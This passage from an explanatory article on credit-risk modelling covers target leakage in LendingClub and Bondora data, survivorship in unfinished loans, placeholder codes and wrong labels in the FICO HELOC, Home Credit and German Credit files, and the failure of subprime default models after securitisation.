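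LendingClub's own risk grade and interest rate are harder to classify. The 2018 study removed both as leaks, although LendingClub set them before investors funded the loan. An investor choosing among listed loans can properly use them, but a lender replacing LendingClub's scoring with its own can't, because its new applicants won't have a LendingClub grade or rate. A builder therefore has to decide who will use the model, and when, before checking the fields for leaks.

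### With and without the later fields

Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, measured the effect on loans from Bondora, another peer-to-peer lender, which operates in Estonia, Finland and Spain. They sorted the data columns by whether a lender could have known each one when scoring the application. The 46 columns that passed gave an AUC of 0.768. Thirty of the 31 that failed gave an AUC of 1.000 by themselves. Both figures come from same-source tests, and a lender could achieve only the lower one.

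The researchers left out the remaining column because their earlier automatic check, which dropped any column with an AUC above 0.95 on its own, had already caught it. That check found only one of the 31 leaks. The other 30 each passed, though together they revealed every outcome. A builder who screens fields one at a time for suspiciously good predictions could therefore miss nearly all the leaks.

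A field's name can also be misleading. In a set of loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, the "loan term" field seems to reflect how long many loans actually lasted rather than the term agreed at the start. Liashkov and colleagues found a default rate of 3.6% when the term was a multiple of 12 months and 87.7% when it wasn't. They link the multiples of 12 to loans that ran their full term, and they removed the field.

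An AUC of 1.000 would make most builders suspicious, but smaller leaks can produce believable scores. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested ten models for detecting heart disease, all of which had an AUC of about 0.89. After the researchers removed two fields that recorded events after diagnosis, all ten fell to about 0.84. Comparing the models would not have revealed the leak, because it raised all their scores by about the same amount. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) found a larger effect in a model meant to predict students' results after seven days of a course. Its AUC was 0.715 with the information available by then and 0.967 with later records added.

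### Loans that have not finished

Even with the later fields removed, many recent loans have no final outcome. A three-year loan made in early 2018 was still running when the 2007–2018 file ended, unless the borrower had already defaulted or paid it off early. Researchers usually keep only finished loans, so their sample from the most recent years contains only defaults and early repayments.

Suppose a lender made 1,000 three-year loans a year before the file ends, and 150 of them will eventually default. So far 60 borrowers have defaulted, 100 have repaid early and 840 are still paying. Among the 160 finished loans, the default rate is 37.5% instead of 15%. The rate can also be too low, because lenders write off a loan only after months of missed payments. If the lender has written off only ten loans so far, the rate among finished loans is 9%.

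The filter also changes what the model learns. Most of the 840 missing borrowers will repay on schedule. Without them, the model has to learn to recognize good borrowers from people who repaid unusually fast. It may then give too much weight to signs of spare cash and underrate people who would have paid every month.

The date of a loan can become a shortcut. In the filtered file, the month of issue predicts default partly because it determines how long the loan has had to finish. That relationship depends on when the data was downloaded, so it doesn't help a lender assess next year's applicants. A check for fields recorded after the loan was made would miss the problem, because the issue date is already known by then. A random test sample would miss it too, because the sample has been through the same filter. Núñez Mora and colleagues included the month of issue among their nine inputs,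 for loans made as late as 2020.

The filter can remove much of the data. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dropped almost 800,000 LendingClub loans that borrowers were still repaying, slightly more than it kept (over 600,000 paid and over 150,000 defaulted). *The Challenger* (2025) excluded the last eight months of 2017 because their default rates were abnormally high. Either unfinished loans or a real increase in defaults could explain those rates.

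Splitting the loans by date does not necessarily help. Liashkov and colleagues point to BeyondArena, a collection of prediction tasks that trains models on finished LendingClub loans made before 2016 and tests them on loans from 2016. Because there is no gap between the two periods, the training data include outcomes not yet known when the test period began. The last training loans also over-represent early defaults and early repayments.

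One remedy is to use only loans old enough to have finished. *Gradient Boosting Survival Tree with Applications in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data up to the end of 2015 and excluded loans made after 2013, which had less than 24 months of observations. It also used survival analysis, which estimates when a default happens and so can learn from unfinished loans. A loan still in good standing after 26 months counts as 26 months without a default, with its later outcome unknown.

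Both LendingClub problems fit Kapoor and Narayanan's classification of leakage. Later payments are inputs the model cannot legitimately use, and the finished-loan filter produces a test sample that doesn't represent the people the model is meant to assess. Their main case study was on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared far better than logistic regression. Correcting the leakage removed most of that advantage.

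### Machine learning against regression on later loans

In *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, Wang and Perkins (2019) made a similar comparison for LendingClub. They avoided the maturity problem by using only three-year loans made between November 2008 and September 2015, which all reached full term before the data ended in November 2018. Their borrower fields came from the loan application.

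They trained a separate model on each month's loans. They then tested it on held-out loans from the same month, which is a same-source test, and on loans made 3, 12 and about 36 months later. Besides logistic regression and random forests, they tried boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The average AUCs for models trained on loans from January 2012 to February 2014 were:

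| Model | Same month | 3 months later | 12 months later | 36 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.509 |
| LASSO | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.685 | 0.526 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.551 |
| Boosted trees | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.573 |
| Boosted trees' lead over logistic regression | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.064 |

The same-month scores are far below the 0.96 and 0.91 from the model with later payment fields. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different loans and inputs. If anything, Wang and Perkins's scores are too high for a fair comparison, because their models also received the change in local unemployment and house prices over the life of each loan. They included those figures openly, to study how the economy affects repayment, but in a lender's model the figures would be target leakage.

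Boosted trees outperformed logistic regression at every horizon, but their lead shrank by about a third within a year and by half after three years. For models trained on loans from 2008 to 2011, the lead was 0.105 in the same month and 0.045 after three years. Part of the lead reflects a weak baseline, because the logistic regression had many inputs and no penalty on its weights. LASSO, which is also a linear model, achieved most of the improvement over logistic regression in the same-month test and was marginally ahead of boosted trees three months later.

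Wang and Perkins attribute the decline to drift. Unemployment fell steadily after the recession of 2008–09, so loans from late 2009 gave a model no examples from the low-unemployment years that followed. Decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the values in their training data, so trees trained on those loans might predict too many defaults later. LendingClub's applicants probably also changed as the company became better known, and it may have changed its own standards. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Perkins inferred drift from the falling scores and did not formally test for it. They also conclude that machine learning eventually does worse than logistic regression, but their average AUCs do not support this. After three years, boosted trees and random forests still scored higher, although every model was close to chance.

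The change in unemployment over the life of the loan was among the most important inputs in all the models, and it is plausibly causal. Yet on loans made two to three years after the training loans, models without such later economic figures did about as well as models with them.

The same-month test also failed to show an improvement. For the years before 2012, when LendingClub made few loans, Wang and Perkins tried training on up to six months of loans instead of one. Accuracy rose on most groups of later loans but showed no clear gain on held-out loans from the training months.

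The 36-month column is the most realistic for a lender. If the lender waits for every three-year loan to finish, its newest training loans will be three years old when the model scores its first applicant. When Wang and Perkins simulated this wait using only information available at the time, LendingClub's own grades consistently ranked borrowers better than the researchers' models did. Boosted trees could compete with the grades only when trained on loans made as recently as 12 months earlier. Most loans that recent would still be running, so a lender would have to train on early signs of trouble, such as payments 30 or 60 days late, instead of final outcomes.

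## Placeholder codes and mislabelled categories in credit files

A lender can catch leaks like LendingClub's by checking when each field was filled in. Placeholder codes pass that check because they are already in the file on the day of the application. A model treats −9 as an ordinary number, even where a person can see that it is not a length of employment. The lender can't tell what the model has learned from the code without knowing what the code means, and the documentation can be vague or wrong. Three widely used credit data sets have such problems.

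### Three codes in FICO's home-equity file

In 2018 the credit-score company FICO released anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOCs), which are loans secured on the borrower's home. The file was released for a contest in explainable machine learning and has 10,459 applications and 23 fields taken from credit reports. In *Heloc credits*, Kurzelewski and Radzikowski count 5,459 "bad" outcomes and 5,000 "good" ones. "Bad" means the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within a two-year period.

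Three negative numbers stand for missing values. The descriptions in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) and *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) together give these meanings:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −9 | No credit bureau report, because nobody retrieved one or the bureau found none |
| −8 | A report exists but has no usable accounts or inquiries for this field |
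| −7 | The event that the field refers to has not happened |

*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* removed 588 rows with −9 in every field, which left 9,871. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) removed 557 such rows and kept 9,443, so it must have started from a copy with 10,000 rows.

The published totals give only a range for the default rate of the 588. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski write that the file has 9,871 unique rows, with the same split of outcomes as the whole file, 52% bad. Removing the 588 leaves the same number of rows, so these are probably the rows that remain. If "the same" means the same to the nearest percentage point, between 47% and 64% of the 588 went bad. The code is therefore at most a moderate sign of risk. It was a stronger sign in the invented broker example, where 64% of the loans with the code defaulted,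 compared with 10% of all loans.

Those 588 applicants have nothing else in their records, so a model has to give them all the same score, and it can't usefully explain that score. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski describe a fictional applicant, John, whose record contains no usable data. He can learn from the model's explanation only that he should bring more proof of his finances.

The code −7 appears in only two fields and should have a different effect in each. In the field for months since the applicant's last late payment, −7 means that the applicant has never paid late. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* replaced it with 84 months, a long gap that counts in the applicant's favour. In the field for months since a lender last checked the applicant's credit, which ignores the past seven days, the paper replaced −7 with 0 months, as if the check had just happened.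 A very recent check usually counts against an applicant.

### How a regression and a decision tree handle −7

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of three kinds of borrower. Those who have never paid late default 10% of the time, those who last paid late 12 months ago default 40% of the time, and those who last paid late 60 months ago default 20% of the time. The field contains −7, 12 or 60. The models below use only this field:

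| Model and treatment of −7 | Never late | Late 12 months ago | Late 60 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Logistic regression, −7 left as a number | 22% | 23% | 25% |
| Logistic regression, −7 replaced by the median (36) | 22% | 34% | 14% |
| Logistic regression, −7 replaced by 84 | 11% | 41% | 18% |
| Logistic regression with a separate yes/no field for −7 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
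| Decision tree, −7 left as a number | 10% | 40% | 20% |

Logistic regression gives the field a single weight, so predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the number rises. The safest borrowers sit at −7, right next to the people who paid late most recently. The best compromise is an almost flat line that even slopes slightly the wrong way. Replacing −7 with 84 puts the safe borrowers at the safe end of the scale and nearly solves the problem. A separate yes/no field solves it completely, because the group gets a weight of its own:

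log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁ × months + w₂ × never late

For people who have never paid late, the lender sets months to 0 and "never late" to 1.

A decision tree doesn't need this help. It sorts borrowers into groups using a series of yes/no tests and predicts each group's default rate. For example, the test "is the number below 2.5?" isolates −7, and "is it below 36?" then splits the remaining borrowers.

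The tree and the regression with the extra yes/no field would isolate the code just as easily if −7 came from a broker's faulty software. The regression that treats −7 as a number is barely affected by the code, so it is a poor model here but would be protected if the code were meaningless. The more flexible models help the lender only if the code has a lasting connection with risk.

Researchers have treated the HELOC codes in many ways. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives −7 and −8 to its trees as ordinary numbers but uses a separate indicator in a method that groups values into ranges. It doesn't test how much that choice affects its results. *TIP* (2017) notes that the codes may be informative about the outcome and also separates them from the ordinary values. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* merges all three codes into one missing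 value, so a spotless payment record looks the same as an absent one. OpenML, a site for sharing data sets, deletes the rows that contain only −9 and then merges the codes to suit models other than trees. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) drops rows and fields with missing data.

*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* leaves values coded −8 blank for boosted trees, which can handle blanks, but replaces them with the median for logistic regression. If the trees predict better, part of their advantage may come from information about which values were missing.

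### A thousand years of employment

Home Credit, which lends to people who have little access to banks, released loan applications for a Kaggle contest. *Home Loan Default* describes the task as predicting which applicants would have difficulty repaying. One field records when the applicant started work, in days relative to the application, so −1,000 means 1,000 days earlier.

NYC Data Science Academy's *Prediction of Credit Default Risk*, a write-up of a contest entry, found the value 365243 in the employment field of 55,374 records. Read as a number of days, it would mean that these applicants start work in a thousand years, so it is probably a code for having no job. The code could cover both pensioners with a steady income and people who have just been laid off, and the employment field alone can't distinguish them. The default rate among applicants with this code therefore depends on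 the mix of people in the group, and it may change if the lender starts advertising to pensioners.

A code this large distorts a regression more than −7 does. Ten years of employment is about 3,650 days, or 1% of 365,243. If the code shifts the log-odds of default by 0.5, ten extra years in a job shift them by only 0.005, so the field becomes little more than a flag for people without a job. A tree can separate the code by splitting at zero and still use the real employment lengths.

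The contest entrants left the code unchanged but altered some incomes, which applicants had reported themselves and nobody had verified. According to NYC Data Science Academy's write-up, they replaced incomes more than three standard deviations above the mean with the mean. This may be riskier than leaving a strange value in place, because an applicant who claimed an absurd income now looks like one with an average income, and the data used by a later model contains no sign that anything was wrong.

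### Wrong labels in the German Credit data

A code can also have a clear definition that is wrong. The German Credit data set contains 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found that German Credit was the third most popular data set, with 35 uses. More recently, *Representation Fidelity* (2026) used it to study whether the records behind automated decisions match people's descriptions of themselves.

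Most researchers got the German credit data from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive that had offered them since 1994. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on errors in the documentation, and the archive added a corrected version. The archive's *South German Credit* (2019) describes the errors in the old coding information as "severe".

The label for foreign workers was reversed. According to Fabris and colleagues, the old documentation implied that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, a student project, reproduces the conversion code for the corrected data. The code swaps 1 and 2 in the foreign-worker field by replacing each value x with 3 − x, and does the same in the field for the number of the borrower's financial dependents.

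A third error concerns a field that combines sex and marital status. In the old documentation, each value covered only men or only women, but one value actually covers single men as well as married, divorced or separated women. Nobody can therefore recover the borrower's sex from this field. Fabris and colleagues found that many fairness studies had nevertheless extracted sex from it to test whether models treated men and women equally, some of them years after the correction.

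The old UCI Machine Learning Repository page described one numerical field as the instalment rate "in percentage of disposable income", but the corrected documentation shows that its values are codes for ranges, so a 4 does not mean 4%. The loan amounts were altered by an unknown mathematical transformation that preserved their order. A model can therefore correctly learn that larger loans are riskier, but the real cutoff in a rule such as "refuse loans above 5,000 marks" is unknown.

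None of this affects a model's accuracy. Suppose a logistic regression includes the term w₁x for a field with values 1 and 2. If x′ = 3 − x is the field with its values swapped, then

w₀ + w₁x = (w₀ + 3w₁) − w₁x′

The predictions are the same, but the weight has the opposite sign. Someone reading the model with the wrong labels would conclude that foreign workers were riskier when the model had learned that they were safer, or the reverse. Fabris and colleagues find that the reversed label leaves numerical results unchanged but can produce counterintuitive explanations. They call interpretability work and exploratory analyses based on the old version invalid. People often look for shortcuts by checking which inputs a model relies on. Wrong labels can make that check misleading, and accuracy tests don't reveal the error, even on later loans with the same codes.

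Whoever assembled the sample also deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank normally had, 300 out of 1,000. A model trained on it will overestimate the risk of default. If the bank's real default rate was 5%, for example, the odds of default in the sample are about eight times too high, and a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 11%. The AUC doesn't depend on how common defaults are, so it doesn't change if the extra bad loans are a random selection. In logistic regression, oversampling of this kind changes only the intercept, w₀, so the weights on the inputs can still be read normally. Oversampling therefore distorts predicted probabilities more than the wrong labels do, but it does less harm to explanations.

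The documented harm from the placeholder codes and wrong labels in these three files is to research. FICO and Home Credit released their files for contests, and researchers use German Credit to test new methods. The codes and labels are not evidence that any lender's working model made bad decisions because of them.

### When a missing value is information about the borrower

FICO's −9 code can mean either that the bureau found no report or that nobody retrieved one. The first may mean the applicant has never borrowed, which is relevant to a lender, while the second reflects the lender's procedures. Both produce the same row of −9s, so a model can't distinguish them.

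Statisticians usually sort missing values into three kinds, summarised in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Values are *missing completely at random* if every record has the same chance of a gap, as when a clerk occasionally skips a box. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on other recorded fields, such as the applicant's age. They are *missing not at random* if the chance also depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. For instance, people with low incomes might leave the income box blank.

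Whether a lender's model can safely use a gap depends mainly on whether the cause of the gap will continue and keep the same connection with default, and these categories don't settle that. If the loan file records the broker, the values coded −9 in the invented example were missing at random, but the model still failed after a software update. Incomes may be missing not at random, yet blank income boxes may still predict default for decades if people with low incomes keep leaving them blank.

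*Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) handles missing values in US mortgage records differently depending on the field. Almost every mortgage borrower has a credit score, so the researchers assume that a missing score is a mistake by the company reporting the loan. They remove records without a credit score, interest rate, loan amount or loan-to-value ratio. Gaps in other fields more often mean that the borrower gave incomplete information, so they keep those records and typically add a yes/no field to mark the gap. This is a reasonable starting point, but it relies on a general assumption about each field, and some of the gaps they keep may still come from a particular company's software.

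*Investigating bankruptcy prediction models in the presence of extreme class imbalance* (2019), another mortgage study, also removes records without key fields, but fills all other numeric gaps with zero. This creates a new placeholder code, and where zero is a possible real value, a model can no longer distinguish a true zero from a gap.

A lender can investigate missing values by trying to predict where they occur. Chen and colleagues did this with intensive-care records, using a patient's other data to predict whether each measurement was missing. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.999, depending on the measurement. For sodium it was about 0.98, and the main predictor was whether the patient had a bilirubin result. Laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a set of blood tests that always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result.

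In a loan file, the same method could show whether the broker, branch or month of application predicts a placeholder code. If one of them predicts it almost perfectly, the lender should suspect that its own systems produced the code. A link with the applicant's age or debts would make it more likely that the code reflects something about the borrower. A link with the broker may also reflect differences between borrowers, because brokers can attract different kinds of customer.

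### Seeing the effect of a code in an additive model

Chen and colleagues also show how to see what a model has learned from missing values. They use an additive model, which replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

In a generalized additive model, each curve f shows how one input raises or lowers the predicted log-odds at every value, so a person can plot it and look for anything odd. The Explainable Boosting Machine is a version of this model that builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can jump suddenly. It can also include a few terms that combine two inputs.

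One model predicts deaths from pneumonia. It assigned high risk to very slow and very fast heart rates, as expected, but it also added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for rates between 38 and 125 beats a minute, a range that includes normal heart rates. The data had no patients in this range. Hospital staff had apparently not recorded heart rates they considered normal, and the file listed a heart rate of 0 for the 91% of patients without a recorded value. The model subtracted 0.04 for these patients. It would therefore predict odds of death about 30% higher for a patient with a recorded normal heart rate than for an otherwise identical patient with a 0.

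This makes no difference on test records from the same file, because no test patient has a recorded heart rate in that range. The model would fail only if a hospital started recording normal heart rates. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. Chen and colleagues corrected the model by hand, lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to the level for 0.

Filling in missing values can create a problem that editing the model's risk curve can't fix. In the intensive-care data, 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip this measurement when a patient seems to be breathing well. A healthy value is around 1,000, but the missing values had all been replaced with the average of the measured ones, 323.6. The model's risk curve dipped sharply at that value because most patients assigned it were healthy. A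 patient with a measured ratio of about 323 is in real danger, but the model would predict a low risk. No change to the curve can be right for both groups, since they have the same value. Chen and colleagues recommend replacing missing values with a number that no real patient could have, such as −1.

More sophisticated ways of filling gaps did not solve the problem. Two common methods, which estimate a missing value from similar patients or from the patient's other measurements, filled in P/F ratios well below 1,000. This lowered the predicted risk for sick patients across a wider range than filling in the average had. The researchers also built an automatic search for suspicious spikes at a field's average, which flagged 4 of the 13 continuous measurements in the intensive-care data.

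An additive model can also test whether values are missing completely at random. If they are, patients with the missing-value code should have average risk, so the curve should be close to zero at that code. Chen and colleagues tried this on artificial gaps in the age field. When the gaps were completely random, the test raised a false alarm in 8% of data sets or fewer. When the gaps depended on other fields, the test detected this in about 90% of data sets. A standard statistical test detected all of these cases but raised more false alarms when 20% or 30% of the values were missing.

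These results come from medical data, but the method also works on credit files. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) fits a similar model to FICO's HELOC file, and the curves for some fields change when another field is missing. A lender could plot such a model's curves to see how much a code affects an applicant's score. The plot can't show whether the code will keep its meaning, so the lender still has to find out where the code came from.

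### Searching for codes and removing them

Credit registers, the databases in which central banks collect loan records from lenders, are too large to inspect by hand. The Bank of Thailand receives 25 million records a month. It checks them with fixed rules, such as allowed formats and ranges, but these miss values that are plausible on their own but wrong in combination. In *A Scalable, Explainable Machine Learning Approach for Granular-Level Credit Dataset's Quality Assurance*, a paper for a conference of the Bank for International Settlements' statistics committee, Yodpinyanee, Nimitsurachat and colleagues (2024) tested ways of finding such errors automatically.

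The researchers used five kinds of anomaly that analysts had already identified, including large loans to small firms and loans whose official risk category contradicted the number of days they were overdue. For each value in a record, the most successful method estimates the share of records with a value at least as extreme, and it gives high scores to records with several rare values. The researchers first combined the fields at random so that the method could also detect unusual combinations. The method then ranks the fields that made each suspicious record look unusual. The top three fields covered more than 70% of the explanations that analysts had given.

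The test was easier than real use would be. The researchers removed borderline records to leave a gap between normal and abnormal ones, and they set the share of anomalies at 5%. They measured only whether the method found errors in the register, not whether those errors had harmed any lender's model.

Searching for rare values is also a poor way to find the most dangerous placeholder codes, which are often common. In the invented loan file, one loan in eight had the code, so it would hardly look rare. Counting how often each exact value occurs would be simpler and more effective, because a single number shared by an eighth of borrowers would stand out in a field that otherwise contains many different lengths of employment.

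Once a lender has found a suspicious code, it has to find out whether its model depends on that code. Caron, Müller and Kriebel (2025) address this problem for tabular data, where they consider shortcuts underexplored, in the working paper *Detecting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Bias in Machine Learning*. They propose detecting shortcuts with special sampling strategies and then reducing them, for example by excluding features, though they describe their reduction methods as exploratory. Using simulated and real data, they report that distribution shifts expose models that rely on shortcuts, because these models fail to generalise.

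A lender could apply the general idea by choosing test records deliberately instead of at random. In the invented example, it could train the model on all its loans except those from other brokers, or test it separately on each broker's customers. If the code is useful only because it identifies one broker, it will not separate defaulters from payers among that broker's customers.

Excluding the whole field can remove too much information. In the example with three kinds of borrower, deleting the field for months since the last late payment would leave the model predicting a 23% risk for everyone, although the real rates range from 10% to 40%. A lender can often keep the real values and remove only the information carried by the code. For the faulty broker software, the best remedy is to recover the true lengths of employment from the original applications and retrain the model.

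## Subprime mortgages: when reported variables stopped measuring risk

US subprime mortgages (loans to home buyers with recent credit problems) are a harder case than placeholder codes, which a lender can repair once it finds them. Default models fitted to loans from the late 1990s badly underestimated defaults in the following decade, although their inputs, such as credit scores, did measure credit risk. One explanation is that lenders had stopped checking what those inputs left out, and another is that house prices fell.

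### Selling loans to investors

Securitisation turns loans into securities that investors can trade. A lender makes mortgages and sells them, a bank pools thousands of them, and investors buy claims on the borrowers' payments. The lender gets its money back at once and can lend it again, while the investors bear most of the losses if borrowers default.

Investors decide what to pay using information that the lender can document, mainly the borrower's FICO credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Economists call this *hard information*, and they call anything an outsider can't verify *soft information*. For example, a loan officer might learn in conversation that an applicant's employer is about to close, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan news item, gives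 upcoming expenses as another example.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that securitisation removed lenders' reason to collect soft information. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people with a FICO score of 600 and a 10% deposit apply to a lender. Of these, 700 have secure incomes and a default risk of 8%, and 300 have insecure incomes and a default risk of 40%. Interviewing every applicant, at $500 each, lets the lender turn away 250 of the insecure group. If a default costs the lender $50,000 and a repaid loan earns it $10,000, it avoids an average loss of $14,000 on each person it turns away. The interviews therefore save $3.5 million and cost $0.5 million.

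Now suppose the lender sells 90% of its loans. Investors see the same scores and loan-to-value ratios whether or not the lender holds interviews, so they pay the same price. Interviews therefore save the lender money only on the 10% of loans it would have kept. The saving is $0.35 million, which is less than the interviews cost, and the lender also gives up the profit on bad loans it could have sold.

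The paper's formal model has the same structure. Lenders collect soft information only if the share of loans they sell is below some threshold. Investors in the model understand this and pay less for the loans, so the argument doesn't depend on lenders fooling anyone. The model also assumes that lenders can't choose which loans to keep. Rajan and colleagues argue that if lenders could choose, they would keep the best loans and still have no reason to turn away the worst applicants.

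### How one score came to mean two different risks

With interviews, the hypothetical lender makes 750 loans to people with a score of 600, and 76 default (10.1%). Without interviews, it makes 1,000 loans to people with that score, and 176 default (17.6%). The scores and deposits are the same in both cases, so a default model fitted while the lender held interviews will keep predicting about 10% after the interviews stop.

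The difference is smaller at higher scores. Suppose only 30 of every 1,000 applicants with a score of 720 have insecure incomes, and interviews would again catch five-sixths of them. The default rate rises from 8.2% to 9.0% when the interviews stop. The old model's error is therefore 7.5 percentage points at a score of 600 but less than one point at 720. While the interviews lasted, borrowers with a score of 600 defaulted only slightly more often than borrowers with 720, because loan officers had already turned away most of the lower-scoring applicants with insecure incomes. A model fitted to those loans would give the score too little weight for a lender that doesn't interview.

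This is an example of the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people change the behaviour it depended on. The weights in a default model describe borrowers whom lenders selected in a particular way, so they become wrong when lenders gain a reason to select differently. As Uday Rajan put it in the University of Michigan item, "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes".

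### Interest rates

Nobody can directly observe how much soft information lenders collected, so Rajan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They used records of securitised subprime mortgages made from 1997 to 2006 and reported results for first-time home purchases. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

If loan officers use their own judgement, two borrowers with the same credit score and deposit will often pay different interest rates. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. This share rose to 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006.

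The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score also narrowed, especially at low scores, where soft information should matter most. For scores from 500 to 599, the standard deviation fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year, compared with 0.05 points for scores of 600 and above. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for changes in other loan terms, to check whether more standardised contracts had narrowed the spread. The narrowing also counts against the idea that cheaper funding simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, because lenders would have charged those borrowers more and the spread would have widened.

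*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the paper, adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This makes sense if the rate had partly been a proxy for the loan officer's opinion of the borrower.

### Predicting later defaults

For the main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average. The regression predicted default within two years from the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of mortgage and whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment. Every input had a separate weight for low-documentation loans, for which borrowers supplied no proof of income and sometimes no proof of assets.

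The researchers then used the same weights to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2006. The predicted rates in the table are the actual rates minus the paper's average errors. The last two columns come from separate models that the researchers refitted every year on all earlier loans.

| Loans made in | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error (points) | Error after refitting, low documentation | Error after refitting, full documentation |
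|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

By 2006 the original model predicted fewer than a quarter of the defaults that occurred. The true shortfall was probably larger, because the records ended in May 2008 and many of the 2006 loans had not yet had two years to default.

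The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits. In the fitted relationship for 2006 loans, a score 70 points lower added about 8 percentage points to the error, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher added about 2. From 2003 onwards, the models also underestimated defaults more for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, and by 2006 the error was twice as large. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal districts, so differences between local economies are unlikely to explain the gap.

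The original model's treatment of low-documentation loans from 1997 to 2000 fits the explanation well. Once the other inputs were taken into account, a higher loan-to-value ratio slightly lowered the predicted risk of these loans, even though a smaller deposit doesn't make a borrower safer. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders may have questioned these applicants especially carefully, or that the interest rate had already captured the extra risk.

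However, the model uses each loan's interest rate without adjusting for the general level of rates, and US mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. For a fully documented loan, the weight on the interest rate is 0.231 per percentage point, so a general fall of two points cuts the predicted odds of default by 37% even if the borrower is no safer. Some of the underprediction for loans from 2001 to 2004 may therefore reflect falling market rates instead of weaker screening. Refitting the model every year reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

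### The placebo test

If weaker screening caused the errors, a model fitted and tested within the early period should do well. Rajan and colleagues checked this with low-documentation loans, predicting defaults in 1999 from loans made in 1997 and 1998, and defaults in 2000 from loans made in 1997 to 1999. The predicted default rates were about one percentage point below the actual rates of 11.0% and 11.9%. These errors were not significantly different from zero, and the researchers found no tendency for them to vary with the score or the loan-to-value ratio. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and a statistically significant 1.8 points in 2000.

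The model would have looked even better on a random test split of the 1997–2000 loans, because lenders had screened the test loans the same way as the training loans. Even an out-of-time test in 2000 would have revealed little, as the placebo test shows.

Unlike the −9 codes from the broker's faulty software, the credit scores were real and belonged in the model, and their relationship with default was real while it lasted, so they were not shortcut features in the strict sense. But their weights partly reflected the work of loan officers, which no field recorded. Neither cleaning the data nor fitting the same loans more accurately would have helped.

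Rating agencies seem to have missed the change too. They decide how much other investors must lose before the holders of the safest securities lose anything. Rajan and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between that amount and the model's errors on the same pools of loans from 2005 and 2006. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its own model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

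The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The researchers had no figures on how much each lender securitised, so they compared different years, between which many other things also changed. All the loans in their records were securitised, including those from the early period, so the argument depends on lenders having screened early applicants without knowing which loans they would sell.

### Falling house prices

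Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, give house prices the main role. They ask what an analyst in 2005 could have predicted, and split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. An analyst could have gone wrong by misjudging either one.

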